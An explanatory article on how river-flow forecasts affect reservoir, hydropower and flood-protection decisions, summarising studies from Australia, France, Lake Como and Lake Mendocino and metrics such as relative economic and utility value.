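Let $S_t$ be the water in storage at the start of month $t$, $Q_t$ the inflow during the month, $R_t$ the release and $S_{\text{cap}}$ the reservoir's capacity. Ignoring evaporation,

$$S_{t+1}=S_t+Q_t-R_t-\text{Spill}_t, \qquad \text{Spill}_t=\max(S_t+Q_t-R_t-S_{\text{cap}},\,0)$$

If a reservoir with a capacity of 400 units starts the month with 380, takes in 150 and releases 100, that leaves 430 units, so 30 spill over the dam.

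Many operators follow *control rules*, which set the release for each month and storage level. Engineers can calculate the best rules by working backwards in time. For every month and storage level, they find the release that minimises the expected cost of that month plus the expected future cost of starting the next month with the water that is left. The calculation also gives the expected future cost for every storage level. Control rules allow for uncertainty, but they use the same historical distribution of inflows every March, even when there are signs of a drought.

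An operator with a forecast can make a new plan each month instead. Given a 12-month forecast, the operator looks for the 12 releases that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{12}C_t(R_t,S_t)+X(S_{13})$$

where $C_t$ is the cost in month $t$, and $X$ is the expected future cost of the storage left at the end, taken from the control rules. Without $X$, the plan could empty the reservoir in month 12. The operator makes only the first of the 12 releases, then repeats the calculation a month later with a new forecast. Engineers call this *model predictive control*.

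The most important decision in a drought is when to start cutting supplies. Suppose a town needs 100 units a month, the reservoir holds 140, and the rainy season starts in two months. If the harm from a shortage is the square of the unmet share of demand, supplying 100 units now and 40 next month causes a harm of 0.6² = 0.36, while supplying 70 in each month causes 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Water managers call this early cut *hedging*, and it makes sense because one severe shortage does more harm than two mild ones.

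Suppose that 60 units might flow in during the second month. If the operator trusts a forecast of 60 and releases 100, but nothing arrives, the penalty is 0.36 instead of the 0.18 from releasing 70. If the operator trusts a forecast of no inflow and releases 70, but 60 units arrive, the town's supply has been cut unnecessarily, with a penalty of 0.09. With 200 units in storage, the operator would release 100 whatever the forecast, and neither error would add a penalty.

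### The same forecasts for two purposes

Turner, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Complex relationship between seasonal streamflow forecast skill and value in reservoir operations*, tested how much this matters. They used inflow records for 1982 to 2010 from four Australian sites: Burrinjuck, Eppalock, Serpentine and Upper Yarra. For each site they designed a hypothetical reservoir instead of using the real dam's dimensions. They set demand at half the average inflow and made the reservoir just large enough to meet that demand in full in 95% of months.

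They then generated 1,000 artificial forecasts for each site, each giving a single number for each of the next 12 months. A setting between 0 and 1, the *injected error*, controlled the accuracy, with 0 giving perfect forecasts. Errors were larger for more distant months, as in real forecasts.

Turner and colleagues tested each forecast on the same reservoir under two objectives. Under the *supply objective*, the operator tries to meet the demand $D$, and each month's penalty is the squared relative shortage, $[\max(1-R_t/D,\,0)]^2$. Under the *level objective*, the operator tries to keep the reservoir 75% full, and the penalty is the squared relative deviation from that level. An operator might want a steady level to leave room for floods, keep the shore attractive or maintain pressure for hydropower. The researchers measured each forecast's value as the percentage reduction in total penalty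 compared with control rules.

With perfect forecasts, costs fell by 40% to 60% under the supply objective and by 20% to 40% under the level objective. Operators gain less under the level objective because they can often reach the target within a month or two, so the later months of the forecast are of little use. Under the supply objective, they can use all 12 months of the forecast during a drought.

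With imperfect forecasts, the two objectives gave very different results:

| Reservoir | Injected error | Change in cost, supply objective | Change in cost, level objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrinjuck | 0.2 | between 5% higher and 40% lower | 24% to 26% lower |
| Serpentine | 0.3 | between 50% higher and 50% lower | 5% to 15% lower |

The forecasts behind each row all had errors of about the same average size. That average was enough to predict the saving quite closely for an operator keeping the water at a set level, but it could not be used to predict even whether the forecast would help or harm an operator supplying water from Serpentine.

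### A few months that decide the result

Turner and colleagues' explanation is that stored water acts as a buffer. An operator with a target level has to adjust the release almost every month, so good and bad forecasts average out over hundreds of decisions. An operator with a demand to meet releases the amount demanded for years at a time, because the reservoir can cover a few dry months. Forecasts affect the release only when storage is already low, which in these records was mostly during the Millennium Drought of about 2001 to 2009.

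An average score gives those few months hardly any weight. Suppose only 12 of the 348 months in the record required a real decision. Forecast A has an average error of 40 units in those 12 months and 10 units in the other 336. Forecast B has average errors of 10 and 14 units, respectively. Over the whole record, A's average error is about 20% lower than B's (11.0 units against 13.9), but in the 12 months that required a decision, B's is a quarter of A's.

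Upper Yarra fits this explanation. It had the smallest reservoir relative to its inflow and usually refilled each year, so its operator had to make decisions more often. Forecast errors there could be about twice as large as at the other three sites before any forecast did worse than the control rules. But size alone does not explain how sensitive a site was to errors. Serpentine was the most sensitive, even though in a drought it would empty in 15 months, almost as fast as Upper Yarra's 13.

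In a second experiment, Turner and colleagues varied the reservoirs and used real forecasts from FoGSS, an experimental Australian system that combines a climate model with a model of how rain becomes river flow. Its 1,000-member ensembles were generally skilful for the first few months at three of the sites, but much less so at Serpentine. For each site, the researchers modelled eight hypothetical reservoirs, with demands from 20% to 90% of average inflow and enough capacity to be equally reliable. The larger reservoirs could get through short droughts but not long ones, so the timing of the critical months depended on reservoir size.

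Under the supply objective, the forecasts reduced costs for 25 of the 32 reservoirs. They helped at all 16 reservoirs for Eppalock and Upper Yarra, and at six of the eight for Burrinjuck. At Serpentine they helped at only three of seven; the eighth was left out because the record ended too soon to judge a late cut. The gains were usually largest where demand was above 70% of average inflow. The critical decisions for those reservoirs fell mostly in the Millennium Drought, when historical averages were a poor guide.

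Much depends on timing, as two of the Serpentine reservoirs show. At both, the operator used the same forecasts for the same river and cut supplies too late at the end of 2006 but at the right time in mid-2009.

- The first had a demand of 50% of average inflow. It refilled after the mistake of 2006, and the good decision in 2009 saved it from running completely dry. Overall, the forecasts beat the control rules.
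- The second had a demand of 80% of average inflow and never recovered after 2006, so every later decision counted. A forecast that was too low had already led to an unnecessary cut in 2005. In late 2008, poor forecasts led the operator to release the full demand, and the reservoir failed a few months later. Overall, the forecasts did worse than the control rules.

Operators cannot know in advance which months will be critical, so Turner and colleagues suggest checking how consistent a forecast's skill is by calculating the CRPS skill score over many randomly chosen blocks of one to six years. At Eppalock and Upper Yarra, the forecasts were reliably better than climatology in blocks of three years, whereas at Burrinjuck and Serpentine the blocks had to be five years long. The two sites with more consistent skill were also the two where every reservoir benefited. Four sites are too few to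 show that the check works in general, but it takes little computation and requires no knowledge of future droughts.

The same reasoning helps explain why city water managers have been slow to adopt seasonal forecasts. A skilful forecast would improve their decisions on average over a very long period, but a manager may face only a few serious droughts in a career, and the public will notice if the forecast fails in one of them.

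### Why planning with an ensemble is harder

Turner and colleagues reduced each FoGSS ensemble to its median before planning, which discards the information about uncertainty. They did this because planning with a whole ensemble is difficult when the operator can change the plan later.

Suppose the town with 140 units in storage has a 50% chance of receiving 60 more in the second month and a 50% chance of receiving none. If it fixes both releases in advance, they can't add up to more than 140, because the reservoir has to be able to deliver them even if no water arrives. The fixed plan with the lowest expected cost is therefore to release 70 units each month, the same as if the drought were certain.

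The operator will know by the second month whether the water has arrived, and can release more if it has, so the best first release is 80. The town then goes short by 20% now, and by 40% next month only if the inflow fails, for an expected cost of 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.12. Releasing 70 now and then adapting has an expected cost of 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.135. An operator who plans as if later decisions were fixed will therefore release too little at first.

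*Multi-stage stochastic optimisation* avoids this by arranging the scenarios in a tree. Scenarios that the operator can't yet tell apart share a branch, and therefore a release, until new information separates them. Even with only two possible inflows a month, a 12-month tree has 4,096 paths. An ensemble is also a set of separate 12-month sequences, so someone has to decide where they branch, and different choices can lead to different releases. Turner and colleagues judged the method too laborious, and its results too hard to interpret, for their experiments.

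A single-number forecast can work well if the operator makes a new plan every month. In the example, the mean inflow is 30 units, so the operator would plan on a total of 170 and release 85 now. The expected cost is about 0.124, only 3% above the best possible and lower than with the fixed plan. Using the median is riskier. If the chance of inflow were 60%, the median forecast would be 60 units, the operator would release 100, and the expected cost would be 0.144, compared with a best possible 0.103. Some of the losses with FoGSS may therefore have come from using the median rather than from the forecasts themselves.

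### What forecast errors cost a hydropower dam

A hydropower operator sells the energy in the water and usually cares when the water is released. The power from a dam is proportional to the flow through its turbines times the *head*, the height from which the water falls. The operator wants to run the turbines when electricity is expensive, keep the head high and avoid spilling water that could have generated power.

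Cassagnole, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of the quality of hydrological forecasts on the management and revenue*, studied which kinds of forecast error cost such an operator the most. They used four years of river flows from ten catchments in south-eastern France, and actual hourly electricity prices. Each simulated reservoir could hold five days of average inflow, and its turbines could pass three times the average inflow. An operator with average inflow can therefore run the turbines at full power for about eight hours a day, and earns the most by choosing the eight hours with the highest prices.

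The researchers generated four types of seven-day ensemble forecasts: unbiased, too high, too low, and "underdispersed", in which high flows were forecast too low and low flows too high. Every day, a computer program used the ensemble mean to plan releases for the next seven days, then carried out the first day of the plan with the actual inflow.

The unbiased forecasts led to the smallest loss of revenue compared with perfect forecasts. For the other types, the median results at the highest level of error were:

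| Type of forecast | Average bias | Loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | +37% | 3% |
| Too low | −18% | 1.5% |
| Underdispersed | −11.5% | 1% |

An operator who expects too much water schedules too many hours of generation and draws the reservoir down to make room. When the water doesn't arrive, the turbines have to run at partial power, often at hours with lower prices. Operators generated almost the same total as with perfect forecasts, so nearly all of the loss came from poor timing. The median operator ran the turbines near full power for about 500 fewer hours over the four years.

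An operator who expects too little water holds it back, the reservoir fills unexpectedly, and the turbines then have to run at whatever hours are available. They ran for up to 7.4% more hours than with perfect forecasts but produced 0.6% less electricity. In some catchments, forecasts that missed high flows increased the amount of spilled water by about 80%. Cassagnole and colleagues did not put a separate cost on spills, so underestimation could be the more expensive error at a dam with homes downstream.

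They conclude that removing overestimation is particularly important. But the forecasts that were too high had about twice the bias of those that were too low, so their figures do not show that overestimation is worse than underestimation of the same size. The loss per percentage point of bias was nearly the same for all three types, a little over 0.08% of revenue, so the size of the bias may matter more than its direction.

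The experiment also can't show what losses a badly estimated spread would cause, because the program used only the ensemble mean. The losses from the underdispersed forecasts must have come from errors in that mean. By RMSE and CRPS, the underdispersed forecasts were about as good as the forecasts that were too low, but the operators' losses were a third smaller.

Skill and value were much more closely related here than in Turner's water-supply experiments, and the four types ranked similarly by CRPS and by revenue. The small reservoirs are a likely reason. With only five days of storage, the operator has to act on the forecast every day, much like one holding a target level. Cassagnole and colleagues cite an earlier study of six reservoirs on the Missouri River that is consistent with this explanation. The difference in revenue between perfect and no-skill forecasts was 1.8% with the actual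 reservoirs, but 7.1% with a smaller capacity.

### Which dams can use a forecast

Published estimates of how much seasonal forecasts benefit hydropower range from 1.2% in California's Sierra Nevada to over 40% on the Columbia River. To explain this range, *Unfolding the relationship between seasonal forecast skill and value in hydropower production* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2022) simulated 735 dams worldwide with no other dams upstream. It compared each dam's electricity production from 1958 to 2000 under control rules, perfect seven-month forecasts and realistic ones. The realistic forecasts were statistical and used ocean and air pressure patterns, snowfall, soil moisture and recent inflow.

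| | Perfect forecasts | Realistic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Dams that produced more than with control rules | 94% | 25% |
| Average change | +4.7% across all dams | +2.3% across the dams that gained |
| Extra electricity a year | 24 TWh | 1.7 TWh at the dams that gained |

Lee and colleagues rated the average realistic forecast as fair, using an accuracy measure that combines correlation, bias and variability. A perfect forecast scores 1 on this measure, and the forecasts for fewer than 20% of dams scored below 0.5. Many dams with reasonable forecasts still produced less electricity than they would have with control rules. The control rules were a demanding comparison because they already took account of the previous month's inflow.

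Two design features largely determined whether a dam could gain from perfect forecasts. The first was the time that average inflow would take to fill the reservoir. Above ten months, a large gain was highly unlikely, because the stored water was a sufficient buffer. The second was how much of the head, the height the water falls, came from the depth of the reservoir itself. If the water falls 100 metres and the reservoir is 90 metres deep, letting the level drop greatly reduces power output, so it helps to know when the next inflow will come. If the reservoir is only 10 metres deep and the water falls the rest of the way down a hillside, the head barely changes. Using these two features alone, Lee and colleagues correctly predicted whether the gain would be above average for 78.5% of dams. Always guessing "no" would have been right for 63%.

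For the 269 dams with above-average potential, the study also examined how much of that potential realistic forecasts could deliver. They delivered more when they were more accurate and when the inflow often exceeded what the dam's turbines could pass. Suppose the turbines can take 100 units, the forecast is 150 and the actual inflow is 130. The operator runs them at full power either way, so the error is harmless. Forecast error and excess inflow together explained only about 31% of the variation between dams, so they are a rough guide at best.

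Only 9% of dams had both accurate forecasts and high potential to benefit from them. Another 28% had high potential but poor forecasts, many of them in humid subtropical regions such as the south-east of China, the United States and Australia. Better forecasts would probably be most valuable at these dams. They would make little difference at a dam that has two years of storage and where the water drops a long way down a hillside.

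The 25% figure probably understates what the forecasts could do, because the simulated operator, as in Turner's experiments, treated a single-valued forecast as certain and never fell back on the control rules. Probabilistic forecasts would help an operator judge when to use those rules instead. *The application of sub-seasonal to seasonal (S2S) predictions for hydropower forecasting* (Graham, Browell and colleagues, 2021) describes calibrated inflow probabilities for a reservoir in the Scottish Highlands that were better than climatology up to six weeks ahead. A simplified cost model suggested that these forecasts had economic value, although Scottish operators were using single-valued forecasts for no more than 14 days ahead.

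### Learning the release rule and the forecast together

Another way to avoid trusting a forecast too much is to learn from past data how releases should depend on it. The forecast becomes one more input to the control rules, alongside the date and the water level. The rules can then correct for forecasts that are usually too low and give little weight to forecasts that are not very informative.

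Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (2025), applied this idea to Lake Como in northern Italy. The lake's operator has to prevent floods in the city of Como, supply farms and power plants downstream, and keep the lake from falling too low in summer. Three forecasts were available:

- a single-valued forecast for the next 60 hours, from a model calibrated for the lake
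- a European ensemble for the next 46 days
- a European seasonal ensemble for up to six months.

The European forecasts had not been calibrated for Lake Como and were much too dry. Their CRPS was worse than that of climatology, but they followed changes in the inflow more closely.

The researchers wrote the release rule as a flexible formula. Some of its parameters set how releases responded to the date, lake level and forecast, while others determined which forecast to use and how many days of it to average. In each run, a search algorithm simulated the lake from 1999 to 2018 with two million combinations of parameters and kept those that no other combination beat on all three goals at once. These combinations make different trade-offs between the goals, and the operator can choose among them.

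They compared sets of rules by *hypervolume*, which measures how close the trade-offs offered by a whole set come to the ideal. The new rules scored 18% higher than rules without a forecast and 6% higher than rules from an older two-step method, which first selects a forecast and then looks for the best rule to use with it. The two-step method selected the 46-day ensemble, averaged over 14 days, because it best explained the releases that an operator with perfect foresight would have made. When the search evaluated each forecast by its effect on the lake, it consistently selected the three-day forecast instead.

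With perfect forecasts, the preferred forecast length was 20 to 25 days, so longer forecasts are more useful in principle, but the real ones were not accurate enough. The three-day forecast was reliable enough for the operator to safely keep the lake closer to the flood limit in spring and have more water for the summer. This forecast was less valuable under rules that accepted more days of flooding, since the operator could then store extra water without it.

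Adding quantiles or the variance of the ensembles brought no noticeable improvement, but uncertainty may still matter at Lake Como. The ensembles were biased, and the learned rules already allow for the typical error of the three-day forecast, because the search tested them on 20 years of accurate and inaccurate forecasts. However, the rules can't respond to a day when that forecast is less certain than usual.

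The results may be too favorable for two reasons. Zanutto and colleagues appear to have designed and tested the rules on the same 20 years. They also used artificial three-day forecasts for the first 15 years, because real ones existed only from 2014.

### Forecast-informed releases in California

Even a perfect forecast has no value to an operator who isn't allowed to act on it. The flood-control manual for Lake Mendocino, north of San Francisco, dates from 1959 and had minor revisions in 1986. It required the US Army Corps of Engineers, which runs the dam for flood control, to keep part of the reservoir empty in winter. After a storm filled that space, the Corps had to release the water "regardless of the upcoming weather", as one of its managers told the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. If no more storms came, the region went into summer with less water than it could have had.

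*Forecast-informed reservoir operations* (FIRO) relax this requirement. The Corps can keep some of the water when forecasts show no major storm, and release it in time if they show one coming. Much of the benefit comes from forecasts of dry weather, just as a road authority with cheap salt gains most from forecasts that rule out ice.

In *Ensemble Flow Forecasts for Risk Based Reservoir Operations of Lake Mendocino*, Delaney, Mendoza and colleagues proposed setting releases according to the risk estimated from an ensemble of flow forecasts. As a simplified example, suppose the operator accepts a 10% risk of exceeding a safe storage level within the next week. If 8 of the 40 scenarios in the ensemble exceed it, the operator releases enough water to reduce that number to 4. This method uses the whole ensemble but avoids most of the difficulties of a scenario tree.

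Field trials at Lake Mendocino began in 2017, according to UC San Diego's *New forecast informed decision making tool implemented at Lake Mendocino*. In October 2025, the lake became the first with a Corps manual that formally authorises the method. The new manual lets the Corps store up to 11,650 acre-feet of water (about 14 million cubic metres, or 10% of the lake's total capacity) in space previously reserved for floods.

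The extra storage has helped in dry years. Sonoma Water, the local water agency, reports that the Corps captured an additional 11,000 acre-feet in the 2020 water year. CW3E, the research centre at Scripps that leads the programme, reports in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* that some of the water saved under FIRO carried over into the drought of 2021 and 2022 and helped keep the lake from going dry. In April 2026, after a winter with much less rain than the one before, the lake held 84,000 acre-feet. A local water official estimated in The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* (2026) that it would have held less than 68,000 without the new procedures.

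PreventionWeb's *New report confirms benefits of forecast-informed reservoir operations at Lake Mendocino* describes an economic assessment that put the benefits at \$9.4 million a year. Dam operations, water supply, fisheries and recreation all gained, but hydropower did not. Testing began at nearby Lake Sonoma in 2023 and has added about 19,000 acre-feet of water a year. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Reservoir management system could save California $150 Million every year* (2026) takes its statewide estimate from a study published in August 2026. That estimate is a projection, while the extra water at the two lakes can be measured.

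Better forecasts could increase these gains, but only if the rules also change. CW3E's *Reservoir Management Tools* describes a bolder option for Lake Mendocino that could raise storage to 111,000 acre-feet, three feet below the emergency spillway. It also suggests that better flow forecasts could allow more storage in winter. Operators of other dams may have less freedom. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026) quotes a 2016 Corps regulation that permits the use of forecasts for planning but ties releases to observed conditions "to the extent practicable". The Corps is now screening its dams nationwide to find where FIRO might work.

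Sonoma Water reports that seven years of interim operation, from 2019 to 2025, did not increase flooding downstream. This is encouraging for ordinary winters, but a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year had only about a 7% chance of happening in that period. Judgments about the method's safety in the largest floods must therefore still rely mainly on simulations.

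## How much to spend against high river flows

Turner's reservoir experiments tested many forecasts on two kinds of operator. In *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023) instead used one set of river forecasts and varied the user's decision, costs and attitude to risk.

The forecasts were for the Murray River at Biggara, upstream of Hume Dam in south-eastern Australia. At the start of each month from 1991 to 2012, a model produced an ensemble of 100 possible sequences of daily flow for the next 30 days. A statistical correction based on past errors made these ensembles well calibrated. The hypothetical users have to decide how much to spend on protection before a high flow arrives.

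### What relative economic value assumes

Relative economic value (REV) was designed for decisions like salting a road, where the user has two options, the cost and the avoidable loss are fixed, and the only aim is to keep the average cost low. Flood decisions are often different. Flood warnings usually come in several grades, a dam operator can release any amount of water, and a town might accept a higher average cost to avoid a disaster.

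Calculating REV also requires a probability threshold for acting. For a user who trusts the forecast, the right threshold is the cost-loss ratio $\alpha$, but many studies instead try every threshold on the past record and keep the one that gave the user the highest value. The curve through these best values is called an *envelope*.

An envelope overstates what a user could have gained, because nobody knows the best threshold in advance. Suppose protection costs \$20,000 and prevents a loss of \$100,000, so the user acts when the forecast probability of a flood is at least 20%. A badly calibrated forecast gives a probability of 30% on 100 days, but floods occur on only 10 of them. The user spends \$2 million to avoid \$1 million of damage. An evaluator looking back can see that a threshold of 40% would have avoided this waste, and credits the forecast with the saving.

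If the thresholds tried include always acting and never acting, the envelope can't fall below zero, so it can't show that a forecast would have harmed someone who trusted it. It also gives ensembles an unfair advantage over a single yes/no forecast, which has no thresholds to choose from. The envelope overstates value unless the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and the record is long enough to rule out choosing thresholds that did well by chance.

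Researchers still use envelopes, which show the highest value over all thresholds. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) reports one for forecasts of extreme rain up to six hours ahead. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) does too, but states that it shows the maximum potential value, not the value a preset threshold would have given. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) more realistically uses each user's cost-loss ratio as the threshold.

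At Biggara, for flows in the top 25% during the first week, users who set the threshold equal to their own cost-loss ratio got nearly the maximum value shown by the envelope. However, these forecasts had already been carefully corrected, and the gap would probably be wider for raw ensembles.

Using one fixed threshold for all users reduced the forecasts' value much more. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.8 got an REV of about 0.6 by acting only at probabilities above 90%, but did worse than with no forecast by acting at 10%. The reverse was true for a user with a ratio of 0.1. This matters in practice because the Murray–Darling Basin Authority told the researchers that it uses a set of fixed thresholds when it works with probabilistic forecasts.

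### Relative utility value

Laugesen and colleagues introduced *relative utility value* (RUV) to cover a wider range of decisions. It builds on a method that Matte, Boucher and colleagues developed for flood warnings in Quebec (*Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*, 2017). The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose a damage function $d(q)$, which gives the damage from a flow of $q$. For a yes/no decision, it jumps from zero to a fixed loss at one threshold. For a continuous decision at Biggara, the researchers assumed a smooth curve, scaled so that the maximum damage is 1:

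$$d(q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.07(q-91)}}$$

   Here $q$ is in cubic metres per second, and the river exceeds 91 on only 1% of days.

2. Work out the result of spending an amount $s$. Each dollar prevents $1/\alpha$ dollars of damage until there is none left to prevent, so the user's outcome is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{s}{\alpha},\,d\right)-d-s$$

3. Convert the outcome to utility with $u(E)=-e^{-AE}/A$, where $A$ measures aversion to risk. A larger $A$ gives bad outcomes more weight. For a risk-neutral user ($A=0$), utility is simply $E$.

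4. Before the event, find the spending that maximises expected utility under the forecast probabilities.

5. After the event, calculate the utility that this spending produced with the actual flow. Average over the whole record, and do the same for a user with a reference forecast and one with perfect information:

$$\text{RUV}=\frac{\bar u_{\text{forecast}}-\bar u_{\text{reference}}}{\bar u_{\text{perfect}}-\bar u_{\text{reference}}}$$

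RUV can be interpreted like REV, except that for a risk-averse user it is a share of the possible gain in utility rather than in money.

RUV equals REV when five conditions hold: the damage is a fixed loss above one threshold, the user is risk-neutral, the forecast is a plain yes or no, the reference is the event's long-run frequency, and protection prevents the whole loss. Laugesen and colleagues used past flows as the reference to compare the two measures. For practical work, they recommend using whatever information the user relies on now as the reference, which is a harder test if that information is already a decent forecast.

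### Two users with the same forecast

Suppose a town's forecast gives a 70% chance of no flood, a 20% chance of a moderate flood that would cause \$40,000 of damage, and a 10% chance of a major one that would cause \$100,000. Each dollar spent on sandbags and pumps prevents \$4 of damage, so $\alpha$ is 0.25.

A risk-neutral manager keeps spending as long as the next dollar is likely enough to prevent damage. The first \$10,000 helps in either flood and prevents up to \$40,000 of damage, so it is worth spending if the chance of a flood is above 25%, and here the chance is 30%. Further spending would help only in a major flood, and the 10% chance of one is too low to justify it, so the manager stops at \$10,000.

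Now suppose another manager has $A=5$, with money measured in units of \$100,000. Beyond the first \$10,000, this manager chooses $s$ to minimise

$$0.9\,e^{5s}+0.1\,e^{5(1-3s)}$$

because the total cost is $s$ without a major flood and $1-3s$ with one. The minimum is at $s=0.195$, or \$19,500.

| Manager | Spending | Total cost in a major flood | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | \$10,000 | \$70,000 | \$16,000 |
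| Highly risk-averse | \$19,500 | \$41,500 | \$21,700 |

The risk-averse manager pays \$5,700 more on average to make the worst outcome \$28,500 less costly. This brings the average total cost above the \$18,000 the town would lose by doing nothing. A manager with $A=1$, who is also risk-averse but less so, would still spend exactly \$10,000.

### Yes-or-no and graded decisions

Laugesen and colleagues compared three decisions for a risk-neutral user. The first was a yes/no decision about flows in the top 10%. The second divided flows into five classes, with boundaries at the top 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. In the third, spending could vary continuously with the whole range of flows.

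In the first week, the forecasts were very valuable for all three decisions, with peak RUVs above 0.8. At longer ranges, the peaks fell to about 0.7 for the yes/no decision, 0.6 for the five classes and 0.5 for the continuous decision. An agency that assessed a continuous decision as if it were yes/no would therefore overestimate the forecasts' value if its cost-loss ratio was close to where RUV peaks.

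For users with expensive protection, the error was in the opposite direction. At cost-loss ratios above 0.6, the RUV in the second week was negative for the yes/no decision but positive for the other two decisions. A user who had a graded decision but measured the forecasts with REV might have rejected useful forecasts.

The town's forecast suggests why. If the risk-neutral manager could choose only between full protection for \$25,000 and none, he or she would do best to do nothing and lose \$18,000 on average. Partial protection reduces the average loss to \$16,000. When protection is expensive, the chance of a very high flow is seldom large enough to justify acting, but some smaller amount of damage may be almost certain.

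It is less clear how far below zero the yes/no value lies. For high cost-loss ratios, the forecasts were worth slightly more in weeks three and four than in week two, although forecasts normally get worse further ahead. Laugesen and colleagues note that this happened with several types of decision and suggest that differences in calibration may be responsible. But all the decisions used the same 22 years of flows at one site, so a few unusual floods could have affected them all.

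### When risk aversion matters

A risk-averse road authority salts at a lower probability of ice than a risk-neutral one, and Matte and colleagues work out how much lower for any yes/no decision. If protection costs $c$ and prevents all of a damage $d$, the user should act when

$$p\ge\frac{e^{Ac}-1}{e^{Ad}-1}$$

which approaches the cost-loss ratio $c/d$ as $A$ approaches zero. The table applies this to a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 and the four levels of risk aversion in the Biggara study, again with money in units of \$100,000. To show what the levels mean, it also gives the amount each user would pay to avoid an even bet to win or lose \$100,000.

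| $A$ | Payment to avoid the bet | Acts above, if damage is \$100,000 | Acts above, if damage is \$10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | \$15,000 | 17.7% | 19.8% |
| 1 | \$43,000 | 12.9% | 19.2% |
| 5 | \$86,000 | 1.2% | 16.2% |

When little is at stake, even very cautious users behave almost like risk-neutral ones. This pattern held at Biggara, where risk aversion had only a minor effect on the forecasts' value for the yes/no decision and a moderate one for the five-class decision, this time with boundaries at the top 15%, 10%, 5% and 1%. The effect was large only for highly risk-averse users making a continuous decision. Someone who would pay \$86,000 to avoid an even bet on \$100,000 is extremely cautious, so the moderate results are probably a better guide for most agencies.

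Laugesen and colleagues then varied the flow threshold of the yes/no decision for a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2. Risk aversion made almost no difference to the forecasts' value below about 70 cubic metres per second, which the river exceeds on 2% of days. As the threshold rose above that, the forecasts became more valuable to risk-averse users than to a risk-neutral one, and the difference grew. Much of this follows from the damage formula. Damage is about 2% of the maximum at 32 cubic metres per second, the threshold in the original yes/no decision. It reaches 19% at 70 cubic metres per second and 50% at 91.

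The researchers chose that formula for illustration and did not fit it to actual losses on the Murray. A follow-up by Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2026), *Software library to quantify the value of forecasts for decision-making*, introduced a program for calculating RUV and found that the value of forecasts in the Murray–Darling basin was highly sensitive to the damage function. An agency that wants a figure for its own budget should therefore probably start by surveying its flood losses.

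A forecast can also be valuable to a risk-averse user even if using it loses money on average. Suppose a forecast gives a 15% chance of a \$100,000 loss on a third of occasions and 0% on the rest, and protection costs \$20,000. A user with $A=1$ acts above 12.9%. Without the forecast, the risk is 5% every time, so this user never buys protection and loses \$5,000 on average. With the forecast, the user buys protection a third of the time and spends about \$6,700 on average. The user is poorer on average but has a higher expected utility, because the \$100,000 loss never happens. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) proves that this can happen to risk-averse farmers. Evaluators who measured only income would conclude that the forecast did harm.

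But risk-averse users are more exposed to forecasts that exaggerate extremes. Matte and colleagues compared three ensemble systems for the flood-prone Montmorency River in Quebec from 2011 to 2014. The operational system took a single flow forecast and added a spread based on past errors. The other two ran a river model with an ensemble of weather forecasts, and one also allowed for uncertainty about the river's current state. Beyond 18 hours ahead, both had a better CRPS than the operational system.

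Even so, the most risk-averse users did better with the operational forecasts when the potential damage was large. The weather-based ensembles often included a few extreme floods that never came. A risk-neutral user weights each of these scenarios by its stated probability, but a risk-averse user gives the huge damage extra weight and spends heavily to prevent it. For smaller potential damages, the most risk-averse users could even have been better off with no forecast.

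All three systems predicted floods too often, so the problem was poor calibration at high flows, which barely affects the CRPS. Matte and colleagues expect that correcting the calibration would improve both quality and value. Their record had only 36 days of flooding, and they had to assume how much the authorities cared about harms such as stress and isolation, so the ranking could easily differ on another river.

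### Value diagrams for continuous quantities

For a risk-neutral user who can spend any amount, RUV reduces to the newsvendor problem. Suppose the user pays $\alpha x$ for protection against damage up to $x$, and the damage turns out to be $d$. With perfect information, the user would have paid $\alpha d$, so each unit of excess protection costs $\alpha$ and each unit of shortfall costs $1-\alpha$. The critical ratio is therefore $1-\alpha$, and the user should protect against the $1-\alpha$ quantile of damage, as the risk-neutral manager did. RUV is then the percentage by which the forecast reduces the pinball loss at that level compared with the reference.

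*A Set of New Tools to Measure the Effective Value* (Le Gal La Salle, David and Lauret, 2025) uses the same loss to draw value diagrams for any continuous quantity, provided that costs rise linearly on either side of the outcome. The horizontal axis is the critical ratio, which replaces the cost-loss ratio. A curve shows the percentage reduction in pinball loss compared with climatology at each ratio. Bars behind it show how much a particular user has at stake at each ratio, measured by the sum of the two unit costs over all the user's decisions. A forecast is useful to that user if the curve is high where the bars are tall. The *overall effective value* (OEV) is the average of the curve, weighted by the bars.

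The test used 20,000 simulated outcomes, which varied with a standard deviation of 20 around a mean that itself varied with a standard deviation of 100. Each point forecast gave the same number for every critical ratio.

| Forecast | Ratios near 0.5 | Ratios evenly spread | Mostly high ratios | Mostly extreme ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated distribution | 80.5% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
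| Distribution too narrow (5 instead of 20) | 80.5% | 71.1% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Distribution too wide (70 instead of 20) | 80.3% | 62.9% | 60.3% | 52.4% |
| Point forecast | 80.5% | 64.5% | 59.9% | 46.6% |
| Point forecast, 0 to 60 too high | 59.4% | 46.7% | 65.4% | 38.2% |

If surpluses and shortfalls cost about the same, the point forecast is as good as the full distribution. The more unequal the costs, the more a user gains from a calibrated distribution. When shortfalls usually cost much more than surpluses, the biased point forecast is worth more than the unbiased one, because its bias provides a rough safety margin.

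The OEV can exaggerate these differences because it averages percentages instead of adding up costs. At extreme ratios, climatology already costs very little, so a small extra cost becomes a large negative percentage. With evenly spread ratios, the point forecast removes about 72% of the total cost under climatology, not 64.5%, so it trails the calibrated distribution by about 8 percentage points instead of 16.

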